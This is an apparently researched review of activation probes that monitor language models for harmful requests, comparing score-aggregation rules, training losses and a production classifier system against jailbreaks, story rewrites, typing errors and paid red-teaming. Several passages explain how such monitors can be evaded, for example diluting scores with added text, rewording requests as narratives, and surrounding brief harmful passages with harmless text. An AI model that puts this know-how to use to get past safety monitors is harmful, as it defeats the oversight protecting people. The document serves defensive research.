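The known jailbreaks in the Gemini experiment are fixed changes to the short attack prompts, such as an added string of text. For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as narratives, and another automated check confirmed that these still drew harmful answers. The next table shows the share of attacks that each probe missed.

| Probe | Short attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
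|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.28% | 42.28% | 28.07% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% |

Dilution may explain the mean's poor result on jailbreaks, since many of them add text to the request. Attention does well on them because the added text is short compared with a whole codebase, and its learned weights can give that text little influence on the score.

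Three of the probes detected the jailbreaks more easily than the plain requests. The unusual wording of a jailbreak may itself raise a probe's score. The test set has no harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, so it can't show whether these probes would flag those too. The people who devised these jailbreaks were trying to get past a model's refusals and had no reason to keep a probe's token scores low.

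Both AlphaEvolve designs did worse than attention on jailbreaks, even though they rely on maxima. They apply learned weights after taking the maximum, and a negative weight would let added text lower the score. That could explain the result, but Kramár and colleagues did not test it. The score that AlphaEvolve tried to improve also did not include jailbreaks.

The stories are a harder test for attention in rolling windows, which missed 42.46% of them, hardly fewer than ordinary attention. A narrative changes the words of the request, so the harmful tokens may no longer score high, and a better way of combining scores can't restore those scores. The EMA probe missed far fewer stories but also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so it may respond to almost anything that mentions an attack. The same may be true of the attention probe that ran with MultiMax, which missed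 only 3.94% of the stories but flagged 70.49% of those conversations.

The final set of stories contains only one attempt at each request, although Kramár and colleagues call the stories "adaptive red teaming". In an earlier version, the attacking model received feedback after each try on whether it had succeeded. Ten rounds with feedback worked no better than ten separate first tries, so the researchers dropped the feedback. This result may reflect the limits of that automated attacker, and it doesn't show how well the probes would resist a skilled person who learns from each refusal. The researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

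## Tests with typing errors

Long inputs and many jailbreaks add text around a request, while typing errors change individual tokens and are common in ordinary messages. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 messages from real chatbot users, and over 40% contained typing errors, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant text. The share with typing errors alone is lower, but a probe that fails on them would miss harmful requests from people who are not trying to evade detection.

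David and colleagues measured how typing errors change a model's activations and how much those errors reduce detection under different aggregation rules. The best rule depended on whether the errors were concentrated near the end of the message or spread throughout it.

### How far one error reaches

In 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, but hardly changed its length. The rotation was about as large in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B as in Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B are 34.6° apart on average.

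Rotating an activation of length R by an angle θ moves it a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2). At 50°, that is 85% of R. The largest possible change in a linear probe's score is proportional to this distance, but the actual change is small if the activation moves in a direction nearly perpendicular to the probe's weight vector.

About ten tokens after a typing error, the rotation it caused in the activations was less than 15% of its original size. The effect of an error on a probe that reads only the last token therefore depends on how close the error is to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mistyped letter ten tokens before the end rotated the final activation by 4.7°, while replacing the closing question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. The effects of nearby errors also add up, with two errors producing a change 1.6 to 2 times as large as one.

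This recovery may be partly because language models repair typing errors internally. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition. When they switched off the 0.5% of neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model that responded most specifically to errors, accuracy on mistyped definitions fell from 86% to 73%. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on correctly typed definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, when the error-specific neurons were switched off, so these neurons do more than repair errors.

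The repair usually works well enough for the model to answer the intended request. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama-3.1-8B replied that the user probably meant France and answered Paris, although the final activation had rotated by 44°. David and colleagues also had another language model compare 594 pairs of replies to prompts with and without errors. It classified 94.6% of the pairs as responding to the same request.

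### Errors near the end and throughout the text

For the detection tests, the researchers combined 29 public datasets into 168,440 texts, about a third of them harmful. The harmful texts include jailbreaks, requests for dangerous help, scams and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. The probes read layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the texts into five parts and tested each part with probes trained on the other four. The training texts had no added errors.

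They then altered the test texts in two ways. The concentrated errors combine up to five small edits, mostly near the end of the text: a mistyped letter in the last word, another at least three words earlier, a misplaced capital, a period in place of a question mark, and a period added or removed at the end. They change 3.3 characters on average. The spread-out errors put a mistyped letter in every second word, as a stress test rather than a model of ordinary typing.

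Three of the five probes follow designs by Kramár and colleagues and read the whole message. They pass each activation through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then combine the results using the mean, attention or MultiMax. The table shows how many percentage points each probe lost in TPR at 1% FPR.

| Probe | Tokens read | Loss from concentrated errors | Loss from spread-out errors |
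|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP, mean | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| MLP, attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MLP, MultiMax | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

With concentrated errors, the last-token probe caught 85.4% of harmful texts instead of 97.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so most of this loss would not have been visible from AUROC alone. Most texts were hardly affected, and the median harmful text kept its score, but the scores of one in twenty harmful texts fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless texts scored higher than before. The researchers had already reset the threshold to keep the FPR at 1%, so adjusting it could not restore the lost detections.

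A more powerful classifier did not help either. An MLP applied to the same last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe. The weakness therefore comes from relying on one position, not from the simplicity of the classifier.

Averaging protects against concentrated errors because they affect few tokens. Suppose a harmful text has 200 tokens, and errors lower the scores of five of the last 16 by 6 points each. The mean over the whole text falls by only 0.15 points. The mean over the last 16 tokens falls by about 1.9, and the score of the last token falls by the full 6 if it is one of the five. The measured losses follow the same order, smallest for the mean over the whole text and largest for the last token.

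If the errors instead lower half of all the scores by 6 points, the mean falls by 3, however long the text is. The maximum can stay high because half the scores are unchanged, and so can the attention-weighted average if most of the weight is on those tokens. The three whole-text probes use similar networks and the same training settings, so the gap between 16.8 and 3.8 points probably comes from the rule for combining scores.

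But averaging can't fully explain the 16.8-point loss. With an error in every second word, about half of the last 16 tokens should be affected, yet the probe that averages those tokens lost only 4.5 points. That probe is linear, and the researchers did not test a linear probe that averages over the whole text. Mistyped words also often split into more tokens, and the study does not separate this effect from the change in activations.

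The last-token probe lost less when the text had more errors. This is probably because the concentrated errors were designed to fall near the end, while mistyping every second word leaves the last word intact in about half of the texts and doesn't change the punctuation.

The difference between attention and MultiMax on spread-out errors is much smaller than the variation between the five test parts, so neither is clearly better. Both lost about 4 points, but nobody chose the errors to lower the probe's score, so errors chosen for that purpose could cause larger losses.

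Spread-out errors also changed the models' behavior more often than concentrated errors did. Replies stayed substantially the same in 50% to 76% of cases with spread-out errors and 82% to 96% with concentrated errors, depending on the model and the type of request. But the missed requests can still be harmful. Across both kinds of errors, the models switched from refusing to complying in 15 of 294 harmful pairs and from complying to refusing in 12.

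All these losses were measured in one layer of one model. Typing errors rotated the activations similarly in other models and layers, but the effect on detection depends on whether the rotation moves the activations in a direction the probe uses. The layer tested was the last one, which may be an unfavorable choice, since Stacey and colleagues found that middle-layer probes work better on unfamiliar text.

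### Three remedies

The first remedy is to change the rule for combining token scores. Each of the four probes that read several tokens nearly eliminated the loss from concentrated errors, but only attention and MultiMax kept the loss below 4 points for both kinds of error. A developer who already runs a last-token probe would have to replace it, so David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the linear probe.

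One approach was to train the probe on texts with random combinations of one to four errors added near the end of each, then test it on the same concentrated errors as before. The other was to add a short fixed suffix after the user's message and read the activation at the end of that suffix, about 30 tokens after the last possible error.

| Last-token linear probe | Caught without errors | Caught with concentrated errors | Loss |
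|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Read after a suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Training on altered text recovered about 70% of the loss without adding computation when the probe runs. Some errors remained difficult even though the training texts included them. Changing only a final period to a slash lowered detection to 93.8%, the same rate as with the full set of concentrated errors.

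There is some evidence that such training can carry over to unfamiliar errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could recognize Korean text with typing errors, even when its training data didn't include that kind of error. Different errors therefore seem to shift activations in partly similar ways.

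*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found similar carry-over between writing styles. Probes trained on normal text and four styles, including pirate speech and poetry, detected instructed deception in four other styles with an average AUROC of about 0.98. They may still perform poorly at a strict threshold, where the typing-error probe lost 12 points even though its AUROC stayed above 0.99.

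The suffix uses the fact that the effect of an error fades with distance. According to Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the researchers' own account of the study, it asks the model to reflect on the message and answer completely and clearly. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the user's message and stores its intermediate results in memory, as it normally does.
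2. The system appends the suffix, and the model processes those extra tokens using the stored results.
3. The probe scores the activation at the last token of the suffix.
4. The system deletes the suffix's results from memory, and the model answers as if the suffix had never been there.

The developer has to retrain the probe for the new position. Putting the suffix in a separate system message roughly halved the remaining rotation compared with adding it to the user's message. The extra processing took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. For 32 requests at once, it increased processing time by about 35% for 75-token prompts, but only 3% for 1,530-token prompts.

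The published tests of the suffix and of training on altered text cover only concentrated errors. A suffix puts distance between the probe and the last error, but that may not be enough when errors are spread out, because they may also change how the model processes the rest of the message.

### Results on unseen datasets

Cross-validation makes all these probes look better than they would be on new kinds of text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained a linear probe on a similar collection of datasets and got an AUROC of 0.996 with cross-validation, but only 0.912 when testing on each dataset after training on the others. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well by recognizing which dataset a text comes from. A classifier could identify the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

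David and colleagues repeated their tests in this way. Even before they added typing errors, accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77.5% and 82.1%, depending on the probe. On one dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, each of the five probes flagged more than 97% of the texts. These failures are a much bigger problem than typing errors for a developer whose traffic differs from the training data.

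Calculating TPR at 1% FPR requires both harmful and harmless texts, and only seven of the datasets contain both. The next table gives the average TPR over those seven, with the threshold reset for each dataset and type of error.

| Probe | Caught without errors | Change with concentrated errors | Change with spread-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 38.9% | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 | 44.3% | −0.9 | −4.1 |
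| MLP, mean | 40.6% | −1.5 | −5.1 |
| MLP, attention | 46.3% | +1.4 | −2.5 |
| MLP, MultiMax | 44.3% | −1.0 | −6.2 |

The probes rank differently in these tests. Spread-out errors reduce MultiMax's performance the most, and the whole-text mean no longer stands out. Attention is the only probe that does best or close to best in both sets of tests. But these differences are weak evidence for any rule, because there are only seven datasets and they vary widely.

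On some unfamiliar datasets, the probes caught so few harmful texts even without typing errors that their detection rates could hardly fall, so the smaller losses don't mean that the probes resist errors better on unfamiliar text. On the dataset where the last-token probe caught 93.5% of harmful texts without typing errors, concentrated errors lowered that rate by 8.1 points and spread-out errors lowered it by 16.8.

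On the same seven datasets, the suffix raised the share of harmful texts caught from 38.9% to 47.2% when the texts had no typing errors. Concentrated errors lowered that share by 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than without the suffix. The probe still caught more harmful texts than it did without the suffix, but it did not keep its near immunity to errors.

The suffix's wording also matters. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) had already recommended describing the monitoring task to the model before reading its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several suffixes on datasets left out of training. One neutral suffix only asked the model to read carefully and answer completely. Two others told it to classify the message, one with the meaningless labels A and B and the other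 as malicious or benign. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a last-token probe's TPR at 1% FPR.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Labels A and B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama, both classification suffixes raised AUROC by almost 4 points, but only the one that named the real classes improved detection at the strict threshold. The neutral suffix made detection worse there, although a similar one had improved it in the earlier study. The two studies used different sets of datasets, and TPR at 1% FPR is a noisy measure, so a developer would need to test a suffix on their own traffic. David and Fomin did not repeat the typing-error tests, so it is unknown whether the suffix that detects the most harmful texts also protects best against typing errors.

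## Training probes to combine evidence during generation

A suffix gives a probe one good position to read a finished prompt from, but a streaming monitor needs a usable score at every token while the model is still writing its reply. Training data usually has only one label for each prompt-reply pair, so it rarely shows what the score should be at each token.

### One label for every opening

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens. In one, the model goes on to explain how to make a weapon, and in the other, it helps with chemistry homework. Each activation depends only on the text so far, so the probe gives both openings the same scores, even though the two exchanges have different labels.

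Ordinary training uses a loss called binary cross-entropy. If p is the probability of harm that the probe reports, the loss is −ln p for a text labeled harmful and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled harmless. When a share r of the exchanges with a given opening turn harmful, the average loss at that opening is

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = r. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out, training on the two exchanges above therefore pushes the probe's output towards 0.5 throughout the opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

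A raised score at a harmless opening partly reflects real risk, since some openings lead to harm more often than others. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) tested this with 500 prompts, each followed by the harmless opening of a reply. It recorded the probe's score at the end of each opening, then had the model continue the reply eight times. In the highest-scoring group, 43% of the continuations became unsafe, compared with about 2% in the lowest. But a monitor that stopped every reply in the highest group would also stop the 57% that would have stayed safe.

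Developers could label smaller pieces of text instead. *PGuard* (2026), a monitor from Alibaba, learns from labels on segments of each exchange and computes its loss only near the end of each segment. Labeling every token would be more precise but expensive, and a single word often has no correct label. The Ant Group researchers found considerable noise in an existing token-labeled dataset. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept one label per exchange and changed the loss.

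### Smoothing the scores and weighting the losses

Their training works as follows:

1. The probe scores every token. The scores are logits, the values before the sigmoid.
2. At each position from the 16th onward, training averages the latest 16 scores into a smoothed score z̄ₜ.
3. It compares each smoothed score with the exchange's label, which gives a loss ℓₜ for that position.
4. It adds up the losses, with more weight on positions that have higher smoothed scores.

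The total is

L = w₁₆ℓ₁₆ + … + wₙℓₙ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/φ) / (exp(z̄₁₆/φ) + … + exp(z̄ₙ/φ))

with the temperature φ set to 1. (An exchange of fewer than 16 tokens gets a single loss, based on the average of the scores it has.) At run time an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token average, and the weights are no longer needed.

The table shows where the weight goes in two invented exchanges, at five positions in each. Both exchanges open the same way. The harmful one then gives dangerous instructions. The harmless one has a passage full of technical terms, which the probe wrongly scores at 2, and then returns to ordinary text.

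| Position | Harmful exchange: score | Weight | Harmless exchange: score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, start | −4 | 0.1% | −4 | 0.2% |
| Opening, middle | −3 | 0.2% | −3 | 0.6% |
| Opening, end | −1 | 1.3% | −1 | 4.7% |
| Next passage | 2 | 26.5% | 2 | 93.8% |
| Last passage | 3 | 72.0% | −3 | 0.6% |

With equal weights, 98% of the harmful exchange's loss would come from the opening, where the low scores are correct. Softmax weighting gives the opening less than 2% of the total weight, which reduces the loss from 1.71 to 0.09. In the harmless exchange, it gives the false alarm nearly all the weight, which raises the loss from 0.51 to 2.01. This larger penalty suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

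The weights add up to 1 within each exchange, so the end of the opening counts for more in the harmless exchange than in the harmful one. The difference would be much larger without the technical passage. For example, if the harmless exchange then scored −4, −3, −1, −3 and −4, the end of the opening would have 73% of the weight. As the *SingProbe Technical Report* explains, the probe therefore learns how to score openings mostly from exchanges that stay harmless.

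Training can also push the opening's scores down within the harmful exchange itself. The weights depend on the scores, so lowering an opening score moves weight to positions with smaller losses. If training takes this into account, the slope of the loss at position t is

wₜ × (σ(z̄ₜ) − 1 + ℓₜ − L)

where σ is the sigmoid. In the middle of the opening, the bracket is −0.95 from the label plus 2.96 from the shift in weight. The sum is positive, so training lowers the score, even though the label is "harmful".

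The weights depend on how harmful a position looks, not on how confident the probe is in either direction. Weighting by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, would put 52% of the weight on the opening of the harmful exchange and penalize the probe for scoring it correctly. The temperature also matters. At φ = 5, the opening would have 35% of the weight instead of 2%. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which uses a related softmax rule to learn about single steps from one label per sequence, also found the temperature crucial.

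Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the softmax to weight the losses on separate token scores, so it is not used to compute the score that the monitor compares with its threshold. McKenzie and colleagues instead use softmax weights to combine the token scores into one number, then compute a single loss on it.

### What each change contributes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people used jailbreaks to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probes read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, and each flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations at its threshold. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was harmful and the probe never flagged it.

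Probes trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens let fewer attacks through than shorter or longer ones. The researchers also tried training on the highest probability reached so far, which is closer to how a streaming monitor behaves. This did worse, even when they introduced the maximum gradually, probably because the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring position.

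The full probe, which reads every layer, let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. The true rate may be higher, because the attacks were fixed and a flag counted as a success even if harmful text had already appeared. The full probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the fine-tuned classifiers did, and setting the threshold on ordinary chat doesn't prevent this.

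The *SingProbe Technical Report* repeats the loss comparison outside Anthropic, on Ling-3.0-flash, an Ant Group model. It uses the same training data and probe design for each loss, and includes two alternatives to the loss of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

One alternative comes from *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that training on the last token alone teaches a probe to be right only at the end, so it triggers late. Its loss treats the first ten tokens as harmless, gives the last ten the label of the whole response, and discourages scores in between from jumping around or falling. The other, Ant Group's own, starts with nearly equal weights and makes them more unequal as the probe's predictions spread out, because scores are unreliable early in training and softmax weights based on them may amplify the noise.

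The table gives AUROC averaged over three test sets. The middle column gives AUROC for whole responses, ranked by their highest token score. The last column gives AUROC for single tokens, which measures how well the probe separates harmful passages from harmless text.

| Training loss | Whole responses | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Softmax weights | 0.988 | 0.948 |
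| Li and colleagues | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| Softmax weights, introduced gradually | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Softmax weighting clearly improves on equal weights, especially for locating the harm. Introducing it gradually adds almost nothing, so early noise doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Li and colleagues' loss performs best on whole responses and worst on single tokens. Forcing scores to rise smoothly from harmless to harmful probably helps the probe classify the response correctly, but not locate where the harm begins.

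Ant Group's results on layers look different from Anthropic's. Ant Group's probe gained little from using more than three layers, and the last layer alone reached an AUROC of 0.977 in the streaming test, compared with 0.982 for three layers. But Ant Group measured AUROC, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted successful attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, where small differences between probes can matter much more. Ant Group's probe is also more complex than a linear probe and may extract more from each layer.

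Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, let evidence accumulate instead. Each token t adds a small risk qₜ, and the total after t tokens is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

The total can never fall, so a harmless ending can't cancel out earlier evidence of harm. But small errors add up too. A risk of 1 in 10,000 at each token becomes 39% after 5,000 tokens. On one of the two datasets that Garg and colleagues used, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses. They also point out that the point where the total crosses the threshold doesn't show where the harm started, because the training labels didn't mark where it started.

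### Averaging the eight highest windows

He and colleagues, two of whom were lead authors on the Anthropic paper, argue that softmax-weighted training still relies on a few high-scoring windows. In the harmful exchange above, one position has 72% of the weight, so the probe can achieve a low loss by recognizing one telling phrase. The same phrases are common in harmless professional conversations about biology and chemistry. The false alarms persisted even though the original training data contained many harmless scientific exchanges, so He and colleagues attribute them partly to the loss.

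They keep the 16-token averages but replace the weighted losses with a single loss, which compares the label with the mean of the K highest window averages in the exchange (K = 8). For the loss to be low, a harmful exchange needs eight high windows, and the eight highest windows in a harmless exchange must be low on average.

He and colleagues also add a penalty for uneven scores, which applies only to harmless exchanges:

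penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ, where pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2) and μ = Σ pₜz̄ₜ / Σ pₜ

This penalty is the variance of the smoothed scores, with higher-scoring windows counting for more. For the five scores of the harmless exchange above, μ is −0.3 and the penalty is 5.2. Training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the loss, so it adds about 0.05, far less than the false alarm does.

A harmless conversation that scored 2 from start to finish would have no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages isolated spikes but doesn't help with long technical discussions that score high throughout, where He and colleagues still see false alarms. Most of their probes also flagged people asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

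Harmful exchanges are exempt from the penalty because their scores can vary for good reason, such as when ordinary text separates a harmful request from a later harmful answer. Extending the penalty to them lowered log-space AUROC in chemistry by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

The next table compares the three kinds of training by log-space AUROC, in percent. A probe that guessed at random would score about 2%.

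| Domain and model | Softmax-weighted loss | Eight highest windows | Eight highest windows and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.93 | 80.96 | 81.68 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 73.45 | 75.52 | 76.22 |
| Chemistry, Gemma-2-9B | 76.41 | 77.60 | 78.14 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.35 | 78.83 | 82.15 |
| Biology, Qwen3-8B | 60.87 | 77.72 | 80.47 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-9B | 70.53 | 82.87 | 84.62 |

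The chemistry gains are modest. On Llama they are about as large as the standard deviation of the results, though probes improved on all three models. The choice of which activations to read made a bigger difference for chemistry. Each layer contains a small neural network that adds its output to the activation passed to the next layer, and probes that read this output directly scored 7 to 12 points higher than probes that read the combined activation.

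The biology gains are much larger. He and colleagues report improvements over strong streaming baselines of 35.55% in TPR at 1% FPR and 16.80% in log-space AUROC. The second figure is exactly the difference between 65.35 and 82.15 in the table, so both are probably percentage points, measured on the biology tests with Llama.

### Are technical terms the cause?

The biology result averages scores on two test sets. One mixes jailbreaks with ordinary chat, and the other contains only biology conversations, some harmful and some harmless. On Qwen, the new training raised the score on the first set from 86.7% to 94.1%. On the second, it raised the score from about 35% to 67%, judging from the published averages. Most of the gain therefore came where harmful and harmless texts share a vocabulary, as He and colleagues would expect.

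Other results fit the paper's explanation less well. On Gemma, plain softmax pooling scored 73.1% on the same biology conversations, close to the new method's 74.0%, while the softmax-weighted loss scored about 47%. Softmax pooling also gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, and it doesn't smooth the scores first, so reliance on a few high scores can't be the whole problem. Rolling-window attention scored only 19.6% on these conversations with Llama, although it did well on very long texts in the Gemini experiment.

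A more direct test, by He and colleagues, puts alarming keywords in innocent prompts. In this test, the new training raised AUROC by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen compared with the softmax-weighted loss. These gains are small next to those on biology conversations, and on both models another probe did better.

On general high-stakes conversations, the new training method beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 0.3 to 1.1 points and trailed the best other probe by up to 1.4 points. These texts are much shorter than the weapons-related exchanges, and many of their labels depend on the whole text. On Llama, for instance, the mean probe scored 98.4% on the doctor-patient conversations, while the new method scored 91.1%.

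### The cost for brief harmful passages

Requiring high scores in several windows should prevent some false alarms, at the risk of missing harm that takes only a few words. That risk depends on how much the windows overlap. He et al. use a window ending at every token, so neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single token can therefore raise the scores of 16 windows at once, and one word can be enough to produce high scores in eight of them.

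Suppose every token in a passage scores the same amount above the surrounding text, with plenty of harmless text on both sides. The next table shows how much of that increase reaches the combined score. The last column shows the rule that He and colleagues use at run time, which applies an EMA with α = 0.1 to the window averages.

| Length of passage | Highest window | Mean of eight highest windows | EMA at run time |
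|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 tokens | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 20 tokens | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging eight windows gives almost the same result as taking the highest one, and exactly the same result for passages of up to nine tokens. The 16-token average removes most of a brief passage's effect, and the slow EMA reduces it further. If the threshold is 5 points above the surrounding text's score, a 100-token passage has to score 5 points above that text to reach it, a 20-token passage 6.7 points, and a four-token passage about 26.

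The overlap also makes it harder to explain why the new training helps so much, because the training requires little more agreement than a single window does. It may help because it computes one loss from an average score instead of a separate loss at every position, but the experiments don't distinguish this effect from that of requiring agreement. The number of windows matters somewhat. Eight did better than four or 16, and He and colleagues suggest that 16 includes windows with little evidence.

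A developer who wants evidence from different parts of a reply could use non-overlapping windows or count the tokens detected as harmful. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a separate model that reads the reply as it appears, stops generation only after detecting at least k harmful tokens. This enforces a minimum at run time, so any harmful passage with fewer than k detected tokens gets through. One version of *PGuard* avoids choosing a single time scale by keeping several moving averages, some fast and some slow, and using attention to combine them with the current activation. A fast average can respond to a short passage, while a slow one collects weaker evidence over a longer stretch. This version detected harmful responses better than one that judged each token separately.

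None of He and colleagues' tests isolates brief harmful passages or involves an attacker who knows about the probe and adapts to it. They acknowledge that such an attacker could surround harmful content with harmless text to weaken the window scores, or word it so that the scores stay low and even.

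## Evidence from red-teaming, live traffic and training pressure

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their production system against people who were paid for successful attacks and could adapt after each refusal. They also ran it on a month of real Claude traffic. The results are good, but they apply to the whole system, and the aggregation rule is only a small part of it.

### How the production system decides

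The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works as follows:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing, and an EMA smooths the token scores.
2. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
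3. The system combines the two scores, both of them logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore keeps slightly more than half of the weight even after the larger classifier has scored the exchange. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives a passage of harmless technical terms a score of 3. A classifier score of −5 brings the total to −0.6, and the exchange goes through. But if the probe's score were 10, the classifier would have to score below −12.2 to prevent a refusal. A rule that doesn't smooth out stray high scores can thus cause refusals even when the second classifier's score is well below 0, which is a reason to smooth the scores even when there is a second stage.

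The researchers combined the scores because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On their fixed set of jailbreaks, the combination let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, and it also beat a pair of fine-tuned classifiers. They chose the weights for that comparison on the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

### A month of real traffic

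From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the 500 may therefore have been harmful. Harmful requests are rare enough that 0.05% is still a reasonable upper estimate of the false positive rate. The month of traffic can't be used to estimate the false negative rate, because that would require knowing which unflagged exchanges were harmful. Users never saw a refusal from the new system, so they had no reason to adapt to it.

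Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% rate it published in 2025 for its first system. Compared with the researchers' own later version of that system, which refused only 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third.

### Four systems under attack

Red-teamers received eight questions about weapons and tried to find one approach that would get detailed answers to all of them. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The largest rewards were between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

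Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The table compares these results with those for the three earlier systems, none of which contained a probe.

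| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
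| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and certain, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because it rests on a single high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the two classifiers in sequence, they would produce one or none about 48% of the time. These percentages assume that attempts are independent, but each attempt is a single query, and one person may send thousands while developing the same idea.

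The absence of a universal jailbreak also warrants caution. Participants in the bounty program found none for the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers like these may not have had enough time with the production system to find one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed the contest for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that got more questions answered. These changes probably made the later participants more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement over the first two systems.

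### Why the rule's contribution is unknown

The fourth system replaced the third's separate first classifier with a probe, added the probe's score to the final decision and protected a different model. The second classifier and the training data also changed across the four systems. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the number of successful attacks.

The researchers argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. This argument is reasonable for a classifier that reads only text, but less convincing for a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations and so has to change when the model does.

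Some successful attacks may have nothing to do with scores. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that software bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

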